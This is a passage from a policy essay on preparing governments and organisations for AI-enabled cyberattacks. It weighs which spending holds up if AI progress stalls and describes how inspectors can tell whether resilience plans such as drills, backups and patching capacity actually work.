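which means when p is above 5%. A centre that did nothing except watch for attacks by highly capable AI agents, with the same cost and the same benefit under fast progress, would need p to be above 25%.

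Backups, drills, patching and DNA screening would remain useful even if AI never improved again. The move to post-quantum encryption would too, because quantum computers might still arrive and the weaknesses found in 2026 would remain. Open models can already attack published fixes, and they could still do so if progress stalled.

Other spending should be easy to stop. The work of fixing flaws would probably slow if AI stopped getting better at finding them, so temporary contractors suit it better than a permanent department. A government can also prepare to use emergency powers cheaply by drafting the order and rehearsing it, without keeping a large staff on standby.

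By contrast, encouraging powerful open models, which Narayanan and Kapoor include in their fourth group of measures, looks best if progress is slow and could be a serious mistake if it is fast. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that promotes open models may not be able to change course as readily as Narayanan and Kapoor hope.

### Resilience that exists only on paper

In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told business leaders that they had to be confident their controls would work during a real incident, not just have controls in place, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

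An organisation that has never run a drill has no good basis for that confidence. An inspector can ask when the last drill took place, what went wrong and who fixed it. If nothing went wrong, the drill was probably too easy. The inspector can also ask when staff last restored an important system from a backup, and how long it took.

The budget is harder to fake than the plan. A hospital may have a policy of patching critical flaws within a week but only two technicians, too few to do it. The inspector can compare the number of outstanding flaws with the number that staff fixed last month. If the backlog is growing, the hospital will not be ready when its buffer runs out.

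Finally, the plan should name someone who can disconnect a system at any hour, and a deputy who can do it if that person can't be reached. Waiting for the leadership team to convene could easily delay the response by a day. Xavier wants senior officials to approve the thresholds for escalating a problem in advance, and warns that AI use becomes erratic when responsibility is diffuse.
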